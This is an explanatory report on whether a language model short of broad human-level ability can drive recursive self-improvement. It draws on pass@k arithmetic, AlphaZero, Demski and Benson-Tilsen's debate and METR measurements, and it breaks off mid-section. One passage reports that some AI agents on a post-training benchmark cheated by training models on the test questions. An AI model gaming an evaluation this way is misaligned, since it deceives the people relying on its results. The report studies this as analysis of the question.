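# Can a Language Model Drive a Self-Improving Loop Without Broad Human-Level Ability?

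## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and for most of that time they assumed the system doing the improving would have broad human-level ability, meaning it would match capable people across nearly all thinking tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Many forecasts of rapid AI progress still make that assumption. If it is right, AI progress can't accelerate in this way until human-level AI exists.

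The alternative removes that condition. A language model that falls well short of people in some respects proposes answers, training data or code, a selection step keeps the good proposals, and the process as a whole gains abilities that the model lacked. The process is a loop if it repeats and each round's selected output improves the next round's system. The model is one component of that loop. Researchers disagree about how far such a loop can go. Some think a limited model is enough. Others expect improvement to stop when the next step requires a concept that is new to the model. A third group takes a middle position, that the loop works but gradually stops improving without continued outside input.

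### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, asking the same question a thousand times can produce many different answers, some much better than others.

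Developers train such a model in stages. During pretraining, they adjust its weights (internal numbers) until it predicts a very large body of mostly human-written text well. Later training uses the model's own outputs. In one common form, people compare answers, and developers adjust the weights towards the kind people preferred. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and the training rewards correct ones. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski described each stage as having a higher ceiling than the one before. In his account, pretraining is limited to what people can write in bulk and preference training to what people can recognise as good, while RLVR can go further because precise grading replaces human judgment. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR adds abilities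 or only brings out those already present.

Every loop has a generator, which proposes candidates, and a verifier, which judges them. The language model is normally the generator. The verifier may be the same model, another model, a program, an experiment or a person. A proof checker or a test suite is an outside check, since its result does not depend on the model's judgment. A loop is closed if every judgment used for training comes from the model being improved.

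Distillation means training a model to give directly what previously took search, long reasoning or another model to find. Suppose a model finds its way through a maze only after forty dead ends. Developers can train the next version on the maze and the final route, leaving out the dead ends, and it will tend to go straight to the route. The computing time spent on the first search thus gives later versions a lasting ability. Most proposals for a self-improving loop depend on distillation at some step.

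### Three kinds of loop

"Self-improvement" covers several arrangements, and success in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

In a data loop, the model produces training data for its successor. It writes many solutions to many problems, a verifier discards the bad solutions, and developers train the next version on the rest. Each round changes the weights, so the successor may also do better on problems it was not trained on. The usual precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

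In a search loop, the model stays fixed. A surrounding program prompts it for candidates (such as variants of a piece of code), scores them, stores the best, and includes those in the prompt for the next batch. Only the stored candidates improve, so deleting them loses the gain unless the operators have already trained a new model on them. In that case, the search has become one step of a data loop.

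In a research loop, the model does the work of AI researchers, such as writing training code, running experiments and proposing changes to how the next model learns. Most forecasts of rapid progress are about this kind of loop, and a version with human researchers in control already exists at the AI company Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks investigating research there. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

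### The older picture

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument requires only skill at designing machines, and would still hold if the machine were useless at diplomacy. Good assumed the other skills as well, which leaves open whether a machine could have the design skill without most of them.

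In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) called a system designed to understand and modify itself a "seed AI". Such a system could start out weak, and he expected it to work at first on small parts of itself, using "simple and clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers", which is similar to what language models do in loops today. But he thought these early gains would be small compared with the programmers' contribution, and that true recursive self-improvement would begin only once the system had general intelligence and a good grasp of its own design. He warned against relying on an unintelligent core to bootstrap itself.

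Yudkowsky also distinguished between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing stock of material, as evolution works on genes or human brains on culture. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the stock also make the improver more intelligent. A search loop with a fixed model is weakly self-improving. Data loops and research loops are strongly self-improving, because their output goes back into the weights or the methods that set the weights. Even in a strongly self-improving process, Yudkowsky noted, the secondary gains are likely to be small if only a few small components feed back.

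On the newer view, no single part of the loop has to be a general intelligence. A model that writes a lot of plausible code but cannot separate what works from what doesn't can still drive progress if a test suite can. But if people choose the problems, write the tests and decide what to train on, the loop already contains their broad human-level ability. The claim that a limited model suffices is therefore stronger when its proponents leave less of the loop to people.

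### From a rare success to a reliable one

The case for the newer view begins with some arithmetic. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who sees only one attempt will probably see it fail and may conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. Over 5,000 attempts, the model will produce five correct answers on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. An exact checker, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, identifies the correct answers, and developers train the model on them. If training raises the success rate on this problem to one in five (an invented figure), the chance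 of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is about 89%. This is called sharpening, which means making an answer the model could already produce more likely.

When right answers are rare, even a small error rate in the checker can fill the training data with wrong ones. If the checker accepts 1% of bad answers, then out of 5,000 attempts it passes about 50 wrong solutions along with the five right ones, and roughly 90% of the solutions the model trains on are wrong.

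A harder problem shows what else the loop needs.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p is one in a million, the number of attempts that solved the easier problem will almost always fail. If each step up in difficulty cuts p tenfold, each step also requires ten times as many attempts. Yudkowsky described self-improvement by plain search in the same terms, as an exponential investment for a linear improvement. To avoid this, training on the solved problems has to raise p on the unsolved ones. If the model only memorises its five solutions, the loop stalls at the next problem.

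The dispute begins with the bottom row of the table, where p is zero. There (1 − p)^k equals one for every k, so the verifier has nothing to select and training has nothing to reinforce. A language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so in practice "zero" means a p too small for any budget. For example, a proof that depends on 1,000 tokens in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right, appears less than once in 10^45 attempts. Those who expect the loop to stop think that new concepts (definitions, abstractions or methods that are not in the training data and that make further problems easier to state or solve) have a p this small, while those who expect it to continue think that earlier rounds of training can raise p enough for the model to find them. Counting failures cannot settle the dispute by itself, because 5,000 failures in a row show only that p is probably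 below about 0.06%.

The formula also applies to only one problem at a time, so using an average p across problems is misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore somewhere near half. With p = 0.5, the formula predicts success on 99.9% of such tasks within ten attempts, but if the model cannot solve the third it always failed, its success rate cannot exceed two thirds, however many attempts it makes. METR runs each task six times, which is far too few to distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in 1,000.

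### How broad the newest models are

Whether today's models count as limited depends on how ability is measured. Broad human-level ability requires competence on nearly all thinking tasks, including ones nobody has prepared the model for, so a high score on a chosen test is not enough. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring ability on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

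ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

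Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result of 62.7%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI seeing the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Standard result is the fair figure for comparing companies' models. The gap is more relevant to this report's question than either score, because it means that part of what looks like the model's ability belongs to the software around it. The word "limited" also calls for care, since a model that looks limited in one setting may not be in another.

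ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

METR's time horizon measures something else, the difficulty of the tasks that a model can complete. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to those times, and reads off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The measure has become a standard exhibit in forecasts, but it has several limits:

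- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check.
- Long tasks are scarce. In January 2026 METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more, and by May it was marking all values above 16 hours as unreliable.
- Horizons differ by domain. Those for mathematics are similar to those for software, but for visual computer use they are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a METR note on the measure's limitations (2026).
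- Equal multiples are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since tried to test models on more than checkable tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam goes further in *The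 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark curves greatly overstate how long a task models can manage in real research.

So the newest models are strong at tasks where a program can check the answer and noticeably weaker at deciding what is worth doing. The question is about models with this profile, but the profile may not last. If models become broadly capable before any self-improving loop contributes much, a general intelligence will be doing the improving, much as Good imagined, and whether a more limited model would have sufficed will matter little for forecasting. A broadly capable model would still need ways to check its work. If a loop contributes first, it may help produce broad ability, and a forecaster who treats broad ability as the sign that a loop has started will notice the loop late.

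GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, is already hard to place on one side or the other. OpenAI judged it to be the first model released outside the company to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI tested Astra and five other models on tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

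## The case that a limited model can drive improvement

Anyone who thinks a limited model can drive improvement has to explain how training on its outputs could give a successor knowledge the model lacks. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, seems to rule this out, because it holds that processing data cannot increase the information the data carries about anything else. If a model's only source of information about the world is its training text, its outputs cannot contain more information about the world than that text does.

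*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on training new language models on the outputs of older ones, points out that the theorem ignores how much computation it takes to derive something from what is already known. In principle, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so records of games by the chess engine Stockfish add no information to the rules. Yet a language model trained on those records learns to play fast chess well without any search, because the records contain the results of the engine's computation. The theorem also stops being an obstacle once the loop includes anything besides the model, such as a test suite or a laboratory measurement, because these add information of their own.

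### How training data can be better than the model that made it

Selection is the simplest way for a limited model to drive improvement. For the model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, picking the right answer out of about 1,000 supplies at most 10 bits of information (2^10 = 1,024). That is very little compared with the length of the answer, but it is the information the model lacked about which of its answers to give.

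Developers often check only the final result, not the steps that led to it. This lets some bad reasoning into the training data, but a stricter check could stop the loop before it starts. If one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right answer and the check also requires a formally valid argument, there may be no attempts that pass.

Search uses computing time to improve the data. When developers distill the results into the next model, that model's search starts from a higher level.

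A model can also outperform its teachers by averaging out their errors. Suppose that in some chess position, each of many weak players finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly assigns the same probabilities. If it draws its moves from those probabilities, it plays no better than they do on average, so it can't outperform the best of them. But an operator can lower the temperature τ, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the best move rises from 40% to 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. As τ approaches zero, it approaches 100%, so the model in effect plays the move the players would choose by vote.

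Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*. They trained three networks, built like language models, on records of online chess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At temperatures near zero, the first two networks both played at a rating of about 1,500, well above any player they had learned from. The third showed no comparable gain. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to variety, since a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes.

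That condition limits how much averaging can contribute to a loop. If half the players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time. A successor trained on the averaged output also has little disagreement left to average away, so further gains need new teachers or a different method. Similarly, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* recommends drawing judges from several separately trained models because they share fewer blind spots.

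### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best evidence that search and training can compound over many rounds comes from board games. DeepMind started the original AlphaGo by training a network to predict human experts' next moves. *Planning in LLMs*, which compares these systems with language models, likens this to training on the next token. AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random play and improved by repeating the following steps.

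1. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of the eventual result, v.
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position in 1,600 simulations. At each point in a simulation it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the average estimated result of the move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
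3. The search's visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they reflect what happened further down the tree. The program chooses its move from them.
4. The program continues in this way against itself until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, z.
5. Training moves p towards π and v towards z. The improved network goes back to step 1.

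*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reported the strength of the final network with and without search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Player | Looks ahead during play? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
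| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |

The network came within 90 points, without looking ahead at all, of a system that had used a large search to beat a professional. Training had turned the results of many earlier searches into something like intuition. Search still added 2,130 points, so π remained much better than p and the network could still learn from it. AlphaZero, its successor, applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. None of these systems could read a sentence, and they are some of the best evidence that a narrow system can drive its own improvement a very long way.

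Programs that learned Go through self-play had help from the game's rules, though, which supply things that most tasks lack. The rules provide an exact simulator, so a program can work out the consequences of any move without testing it in the real world. They also give every game a definite result that no persuasive argument can change. Self-play supplies endless new problems, and their difficulty stays about right because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

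A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* contrasted the sources of improvement in Go and language. Everything about Go is contained in the tree of possible games, so more computation uncovers more of it and is as good as new data. Language, however, is mostly about things outside language. For example, thinking alone can't reveal whether a drug works if the answer depends on a trial that nobody has run. The same commenter thought language models chiefly lacked a way to choose new data, which in Go is part of the search.

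The original AlphaGo also shows that training a model to give better answers can make it worse at proposing options for a search to explore, a difficulty that matters for language models. Its developers used reinforcement learning to strengthen a network trained on human games, but the weaker original guided the search better. They suggested that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

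### Reasoning models as a source of data

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that o1's main value to OpenAI might be in producing training data for later models. Most commentary had treated it as a product that gave better answers to customers who paid for more thinking.

Gwern's argument follows the AlphaZero pattern, with OpenAI distilling o1's successful searches into the next model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had often pointed out that a fairly short search can match the performance of a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. If so, the transcripts of a model that thinks for a long time resemble the output of a much more advanced model not yet built. Searching harder with the same model soon gives diminishing returns, but training on the results gives a model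 that searches better, and the process can start again. Gwern concluded that a company might do better to keep its strongest model private, use it to make data, and sell smaller models distilled from it.

OpenAI's forecast at the time that o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a far lower cost fits this account. It is weak evidence, because a company can cut costs in other ways and Gwern was inferring OpenAI's thinking from outside. He also thought this kind of training might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace. That would remain a possibility until the training showed far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks quite unlike those in training.

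Readers asked him where the feedback would come from when nobody can check an answer, as with a summary of a book. One suggested scoring a summary by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it. Another suggestion was to have models build simulators, which take a lot of work to build but are easy to test against the thing they simulate. In the discussion of *Planning in LLMs*, another participant proposed starting with a correct chain of reasoning and asking the model to insert a particular mistake. The model then practises finding the mistake and recovering from it, and the original chain shows whether it succeeded. Each of these checks works for one kind of task, and none is nearly as general as the rules of Go, which determine the result of any game a program plays.

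### Demski's ceilings and closures

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski tried to estimate how far such a process could go. He gave a best-case limit for each successive training method, from imitating people to passing tests. A model can fall short of these limits, for example because human raters often work quickly and the model learns only part of their judgment. But a test can measure performance far above the human level, so he saw no reason for progress to stop once models had absorbed what people know.

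Demski described two further limits that lie beyond existing human knowledge. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge, a phrase he took from a participant in an earlier live debate, contains everything that follows from combining things people already know. No person can hold all of medicine, chemistry and statistics in mind at once, so a system that could work out the consequences of combining them would outperform every expert on many questions without any new basic ideas. The "inductive closure" also includes general patterns inferred from the facts, everything that follows from those patterns, further patterns inferred from the results, and so on.

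He relied on an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues for the step from facts to patterns. When they trained language models only on examples of an unnamed function's inputs and outputs, the models could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models were attaching a new name to elements they already had, and that this was the unimportant part of forming a concept. His objection doesn't apply to the deductive closure, so a loop might still make large gains from combining existing ideas even if he is right about new ones.

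Current models may still fall short of that closure. Demski said in 2025 that language models explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked for a slightly unusual application. Their proofs of new theorems tended to contain a hidden logical error, often assuming the conclusion. He suspected that the cause was training that rewards satisfying answers over honest admissions of doubt, in which case better training should help. Later results in mathematics provide some support for this view. A participant in *Sparks of RSI?*, a 2026 discussion of early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI), observed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had brought even relatively small models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, where this kind of training should work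 best.

### Only some abilities have to advance

Demski credited *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, with the argument that a model can drive improvement while staying weak at many things. As long as models keep improving at the abilities that AI research requires, chiefly programming and carrying out long tasks, faster research can help the other abilities catch up later. A model that is poor at visual puzzles or running a shop may still write and test training code.

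Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in the live debate, compared this to whack-a-mole, because researchers fix one weakness in language models and another appears. He suspected that the weaknesses had a common source that fixing them one by one would never reach. Demski answered that a failed attempt to make a model more capable sets researchers back little, because they can try again. Each success also gives them a better tool for the next attempt, so they don't need to understand the common source at the start. Bagiński agreed that unlimited retries might succeed eventually, but the forecast they were discussing was for a specific date.

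K. Eric Drexler made the structural part of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before language models could do much research work. He argued that AI development consists of many tasks, such as collecting data, proposing designs, running training and testing the results, and that separate AI services can do these tasks, each with a limited job and a definite end. As services take over more of the work, AI speeds up AI development, although no single service understands the whole or aims to improve itself. Drexler objected to the picture of a single agent that studies and rewrites itself. On his account, general ability lies in the whole collection's capacity to develop a new service when a new task comes up.

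Drexler's account fits present-day loops better than Good's ultraintelligent machine does. It shows that a self-improving process doesn't require a general agent, but it leaves open whether a collection of limited services could cover every task in AI research. The hardest task to cover is deciding what to try when the known methods run out. Proponents of the limited-model view have two answers to how a limited model could do this.

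### When people supply the ideas

One answer is to leave that task to people. Demski described a hypothetical AI that has little creativity but can search all existing research and quickly turn any idea into the best code that people know how to write. He believed that a lack of implementation had held AI back more than a lack of ideas had. A professor's vision for an AI system may take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If building it took a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea in the literature, combine the ones that work, and learn from each result in time to improve the next idea.

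This version is the easiest to defend because it requires the least of the model. But people are still part of the loop, so its speed depends on how much of the work is implementation rather than thought. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at the old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to general intelligence, but doubted it would do so by a large factor, such as more than two. He thought the missing ideas were of a kind that most researchers never have in a lifetime, and that more free time would not produce proportionally more of them. He also thought AI companies were mostly working on something else, so speeding up their current work would not help. Demski asked why those ideas should be so rare. In his experience, someone trying to speed up a typical algorithm can often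 find several small improvements that together make it 10 or 100 times faster. AI researchers can also quickly test whether an idea works. Past progress has included both rare ideas and small improvements, and neither man offered a way to predict which the next step will need.

### When a model trains itself on its own gaps

The other answer removes people from more of the loop. In *Sparks of RSI?*, a commenter who appears to be Vladimir Nesov argued that automating routine AI research is the most plausible near-term route to recursive self-improvement. His reason was that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the only method so far that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. Suitable training can teach a model to play strong chess, while giving it more notes to read does not. At present, people have to decide which skills to train and prepare the exercises. If the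 model could do this itself, it could acquire new skills as it needed them.

A self-improving model would work much like a student going through a textbook. It would identify a question it cannot answer, turn it into exercises with a way of checking them, train on those exercises, and move on to material that was previously too hard for it. It would apply an existing learning algorithm to a subject its developers never considered, so it would not need to invent a new one.

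By a rough calculation, a gigawatt of computing capacity would let a model attempt almost a billion exercises in three months. That capacity costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million output tokens, $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens. An exercise with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 of them. Good exercises would be in short supply because people could never write that many by hand, so the model would have to make them.

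People might still play a small part. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* sketched a system that builds large trees of arguments and finds the open question whose answer would change the most conclusions. It would ask a person that question, train on the answer and everything that follows from it, and build a new tree. The questions might look absurd to the person answering, but each answer would settle many other questions, so the system would need little human knowledge. The tree would give the system a way to choose what to learn next, as the game tree does for Go players.

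How well models can do this is uncertain. *ImportAI 449* reports on a benchmark from early 2026 in which AI agents had to train existing models further. Models trained by the best agent, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before that training and 51.1% when trained by human teams at the companies that made them. Some agents cheated by training the models on the test questions. That is a bad sign for a loop in which the model sets its own exercises, because a model that can choose an easy or faulty test may improve only at passing that test. But scores had risen quickly from the 9.9% reached by a model tested in September 2025.

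Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* doubts that models will soon build high-quality training environments mostly on their own. It also sees no reason to expect a threshold for sudden takeoff, since models already help people build such environments and will probably help more each year. If that is right, this kind of loop would start gradually, and its early stages would look like ordinary AI progress.

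Even a successful loop might level off. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, thinks this depends on whether models' ability to do conceptually new work keeps growing with training. If it does, they may invent better methods than the ones that produced them; otherwise, the loop fills in the gaps of the current method and stops. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains.

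### The argument from evolution

Proponents can also point to evolution, which produced human intelligence from a process that had none. Random mutation acts as a generator by varying genes, and natural selection acts as a verifier by keeping the variants that reproduce. A language model that can read research papers and write working programs is a far better generator than random mutation.

Benson-Tilsen didn't dispute that blind search can produce minds, but he argued that evolution had two advantages that AI training lacks. One is the quality of its feedback. If a small genetic change affects how a brain develops over 20 years and makes the adult slightly better at leaving descendants, selection will favour it, whether the mental operations involved take half a second or five years. AI training mostly scores single, much shorter tasks. Companies also test their ideas in small training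 runs before paying for a large one, so they learn most about whatever shows up in the small runs. He predicted that the resulting systems would be good at whatever gives quick feedback and oddly weak elsewhere. Demski agreed with this prediction.

Evolution's other advantage was the amount of search. It searched over many parts of the design at once, in huge populations, over an immense number of generations. Evolution proves that a loop can succeed without an intelligent component, but it doesn't show how much search that takes. No company has the resources to repeat evolution's search from the beginning.

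Benson-Tilsen himself expected people to create general intelligence about a million times faster than evolution did, partly because short experiments give answers quickly. That estimate is less conclusive than it seems, because it depends on the starting point chosen for evolution. Counting from the first nervous systems, roughly 600 million years ago, it gives 600 years, but counting from the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, some six or seven million years ago, it gives six or seven years. A commenter on the dialogue argued for the later starting point, saying that the common ancestor already had most of the necessary design and that the rest was largely a matter of scale.

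Language models start from a large part of what human minds have written, an advantage over evolution, which started from random mutations. How much this helps depends on whether the text contains enough of the methods behind human thought or mostly their finished products. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was probably one of their main disagreements. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that mathematicians rarely write down their false starts. Demski expected training on long chains of reasoning to recover much of what they leave out.

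### How confident the proponents are

Demski, the main defender of the case, became less sure of it as he debated it in detail. Early in the dialogue he put the chance of strongly superhuman AI by about 2030 at 50% or 60%. Towards the end he worked through the next few years step by step. Companies had introduced a major new training method about once every two years, with chat training in late 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. At that rate they would have time for only one or two more before AI assistants became a large help in finding others. So either those one or two had to be enough, or larger training runs had to be enough before the money for further growth ran out around 2028. He now found this less likely, and lowered his estimate to about 30%. He put the chance that larger training runs alone would be enough by mid-2030 at less than 10%.

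The 30% estimate applied mainly to the version in which people supply the ideas. Benson-Tilsen's estimate for the same period stayed at around 1% or below, and he thought the work of companies like OpenAI had less than a 4% chance of leading to general intelligence by 2030. Their views of the mechanism were closer than their estimates. Both expected AI to speed up AI research to some extent, but they disagreed about how much of the remaining work it could speed up.

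The commenter in *Sparks of RSI?* who favoured automated training gave a median date of 2032 or 2033 for general AI or true recursive self-improvement, with about a 10% chance in each year from 2027 to 2032. He assigned most of his probability to unknown breakthroughs and to abilities that might appear unexpectedly with scale. If it happened in 2026 or 2027, his best guess was that it would happen through automating routine research, but seeing that route more clearly had not led him to expect it any sooner. Another participant expected general AI before 2028.

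## The case that improvement stops without new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects people to build general intelligence eventually, and he expects AI systems to take on many more tasks before then. But he thinks the growing list of tasks is weak evidence that general intelligence is close. His argument in the 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to learn and think.
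2. Computers don't contain these ideas by default, just as piles of steel aren't bridges. Without further evidence, general intelligence is therefore probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore be very unsure when general intelligence will arrive, and spread their probability over a long period.

Demski agreed that some ideas are missing but expected them to be easier to find. He objected to the second step because the same reasoning would imply that bridges are a long way off even for people who have collected the steel and want to cross the river. A commenter replied that bridges really were a long way off for most of the time before any existed. The main dispute was over the third step, and so over how to interpret what language models can already do.

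Benson-Tilsen argues that models improved so fast because they absorbed a huge stock of human writing, and that this source of progress is running out. He compares extrapolating from that progress to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage go from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but that took engines and other inventions.

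A self-improving loop makes its own data, but it still starts from a model trained on human text, which Benson-Tilsen thinks mostly leaves out the process of discovery. Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov wrote about how mathematicians think, but he considers them exceptions. People also can't observe much of the process through introspection. For example, nobody has learned that way how long the brain takes to grow new connections.

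Demski thought further training could make up for this. As a model trained on harder and harder theorems, memorised proofs would eventually stop being enough, and it would have to invent abstractions as it reasoned to keep improving. That explains why training would reward a new abstraction, but not how the model would produce one.

### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen calls the missing ability "originary" thinking. An idea is originary for a person if it arises from their own thinking, even if someone else had it before. He argues, for example, that children largely work out for themselves what chairs are and attach the word afterwards, whereas language models mostly copy the concept from people. An idea that is new to the world must be originary for whoever has it first, but most originary ideas are ones that other people have already had.

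Under this definition, a new proof is not necessarily evidence of originary thinking, because a model can produce one by applying a standard technique to a problem nobody had tried it on. A model can show originary thinking by rediscovering something old, as long as the idea was absent from its training data. Benson-Tilsen said he would expect general intelligence sooner if a model reinvented something like Cantor's diagonal argument, the 19th-century proof that some infinite sets are larger than others.

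He has also sketched an experiment in which researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, leave in the material on ordinary momentum and rotation, and test whether the trained model could grasp angular momentum from a few examples. He would be much less impressed if a model learned the category of things that are red and smaller than a microwave, because that category only combines concepts the model already has. He expected the experiment to be expensive.

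A loop can improve a lot by copying people while they still know more than its model does. After that, it has to come up with any further concepts itself, because there is nobody left to copy.

Benson-Tilsen said that any given performance by current AI can have at most two of three qualities: interesting (new and useful), superhuman (better than people) and general (based on understanding that applies across subjects). AlphaZero's chess, for example, is interesting and superhuman but not general. His rule allows for loops that make discoveries in one field. When a commenter brought up AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better programs, Benson-Tilsen said he would expect many gains wherever a machine can work through algebraic possibilities, but he thought they had little bearing on general intelligence.

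### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen accepts that fluent conversation is evidence that language models are surprisingly intelligent. But the models also fail at things that a person with their knowledge would find easy, so he thinks fluent conversation must require less general intelligence than people had assumed. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update" because he thinks people have drawn only the first.

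Its effect can be large. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing a behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | general intelligence) / P(behaviour | no general intelligence).

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives a system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. They are sure a generally intelligent system could converse and think there is a 1% chance that any other system could. When the system converses, the odds rise a hundredfold, and the probability of general intelligence rises to about 92%. If they later decide that a system without general intelligence would have a 50% chance of conversing, the odds only double, and the probability is about 18%. The same correction applies to each new task that turns out to be learnable from enough examples.

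Demski largely agreed. He had expected conversation this fluent to come with much more understanding. But he also took seriously an explanation that doesn't require revising that expectation, which is that new technology starts out imperfect, as the first aeroplanes did, and gains the missing abilities later. The two explanations fit the models of 2025 equally well, but they differ on whether the gaps will close.

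At least one gap has narrowed since. Demski had listed visual puzzles that people find easy as a weakness, and GPT-6 Astra has now done very well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Demski had asked whether a test of that kind could measure the missing ability. Benson-Tilsen doubted it, because benchmark tasks tend to be short, clearly scored and similar to one another, and he expects current methods to succeed under those conditions.

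### His predictions and his estimate

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

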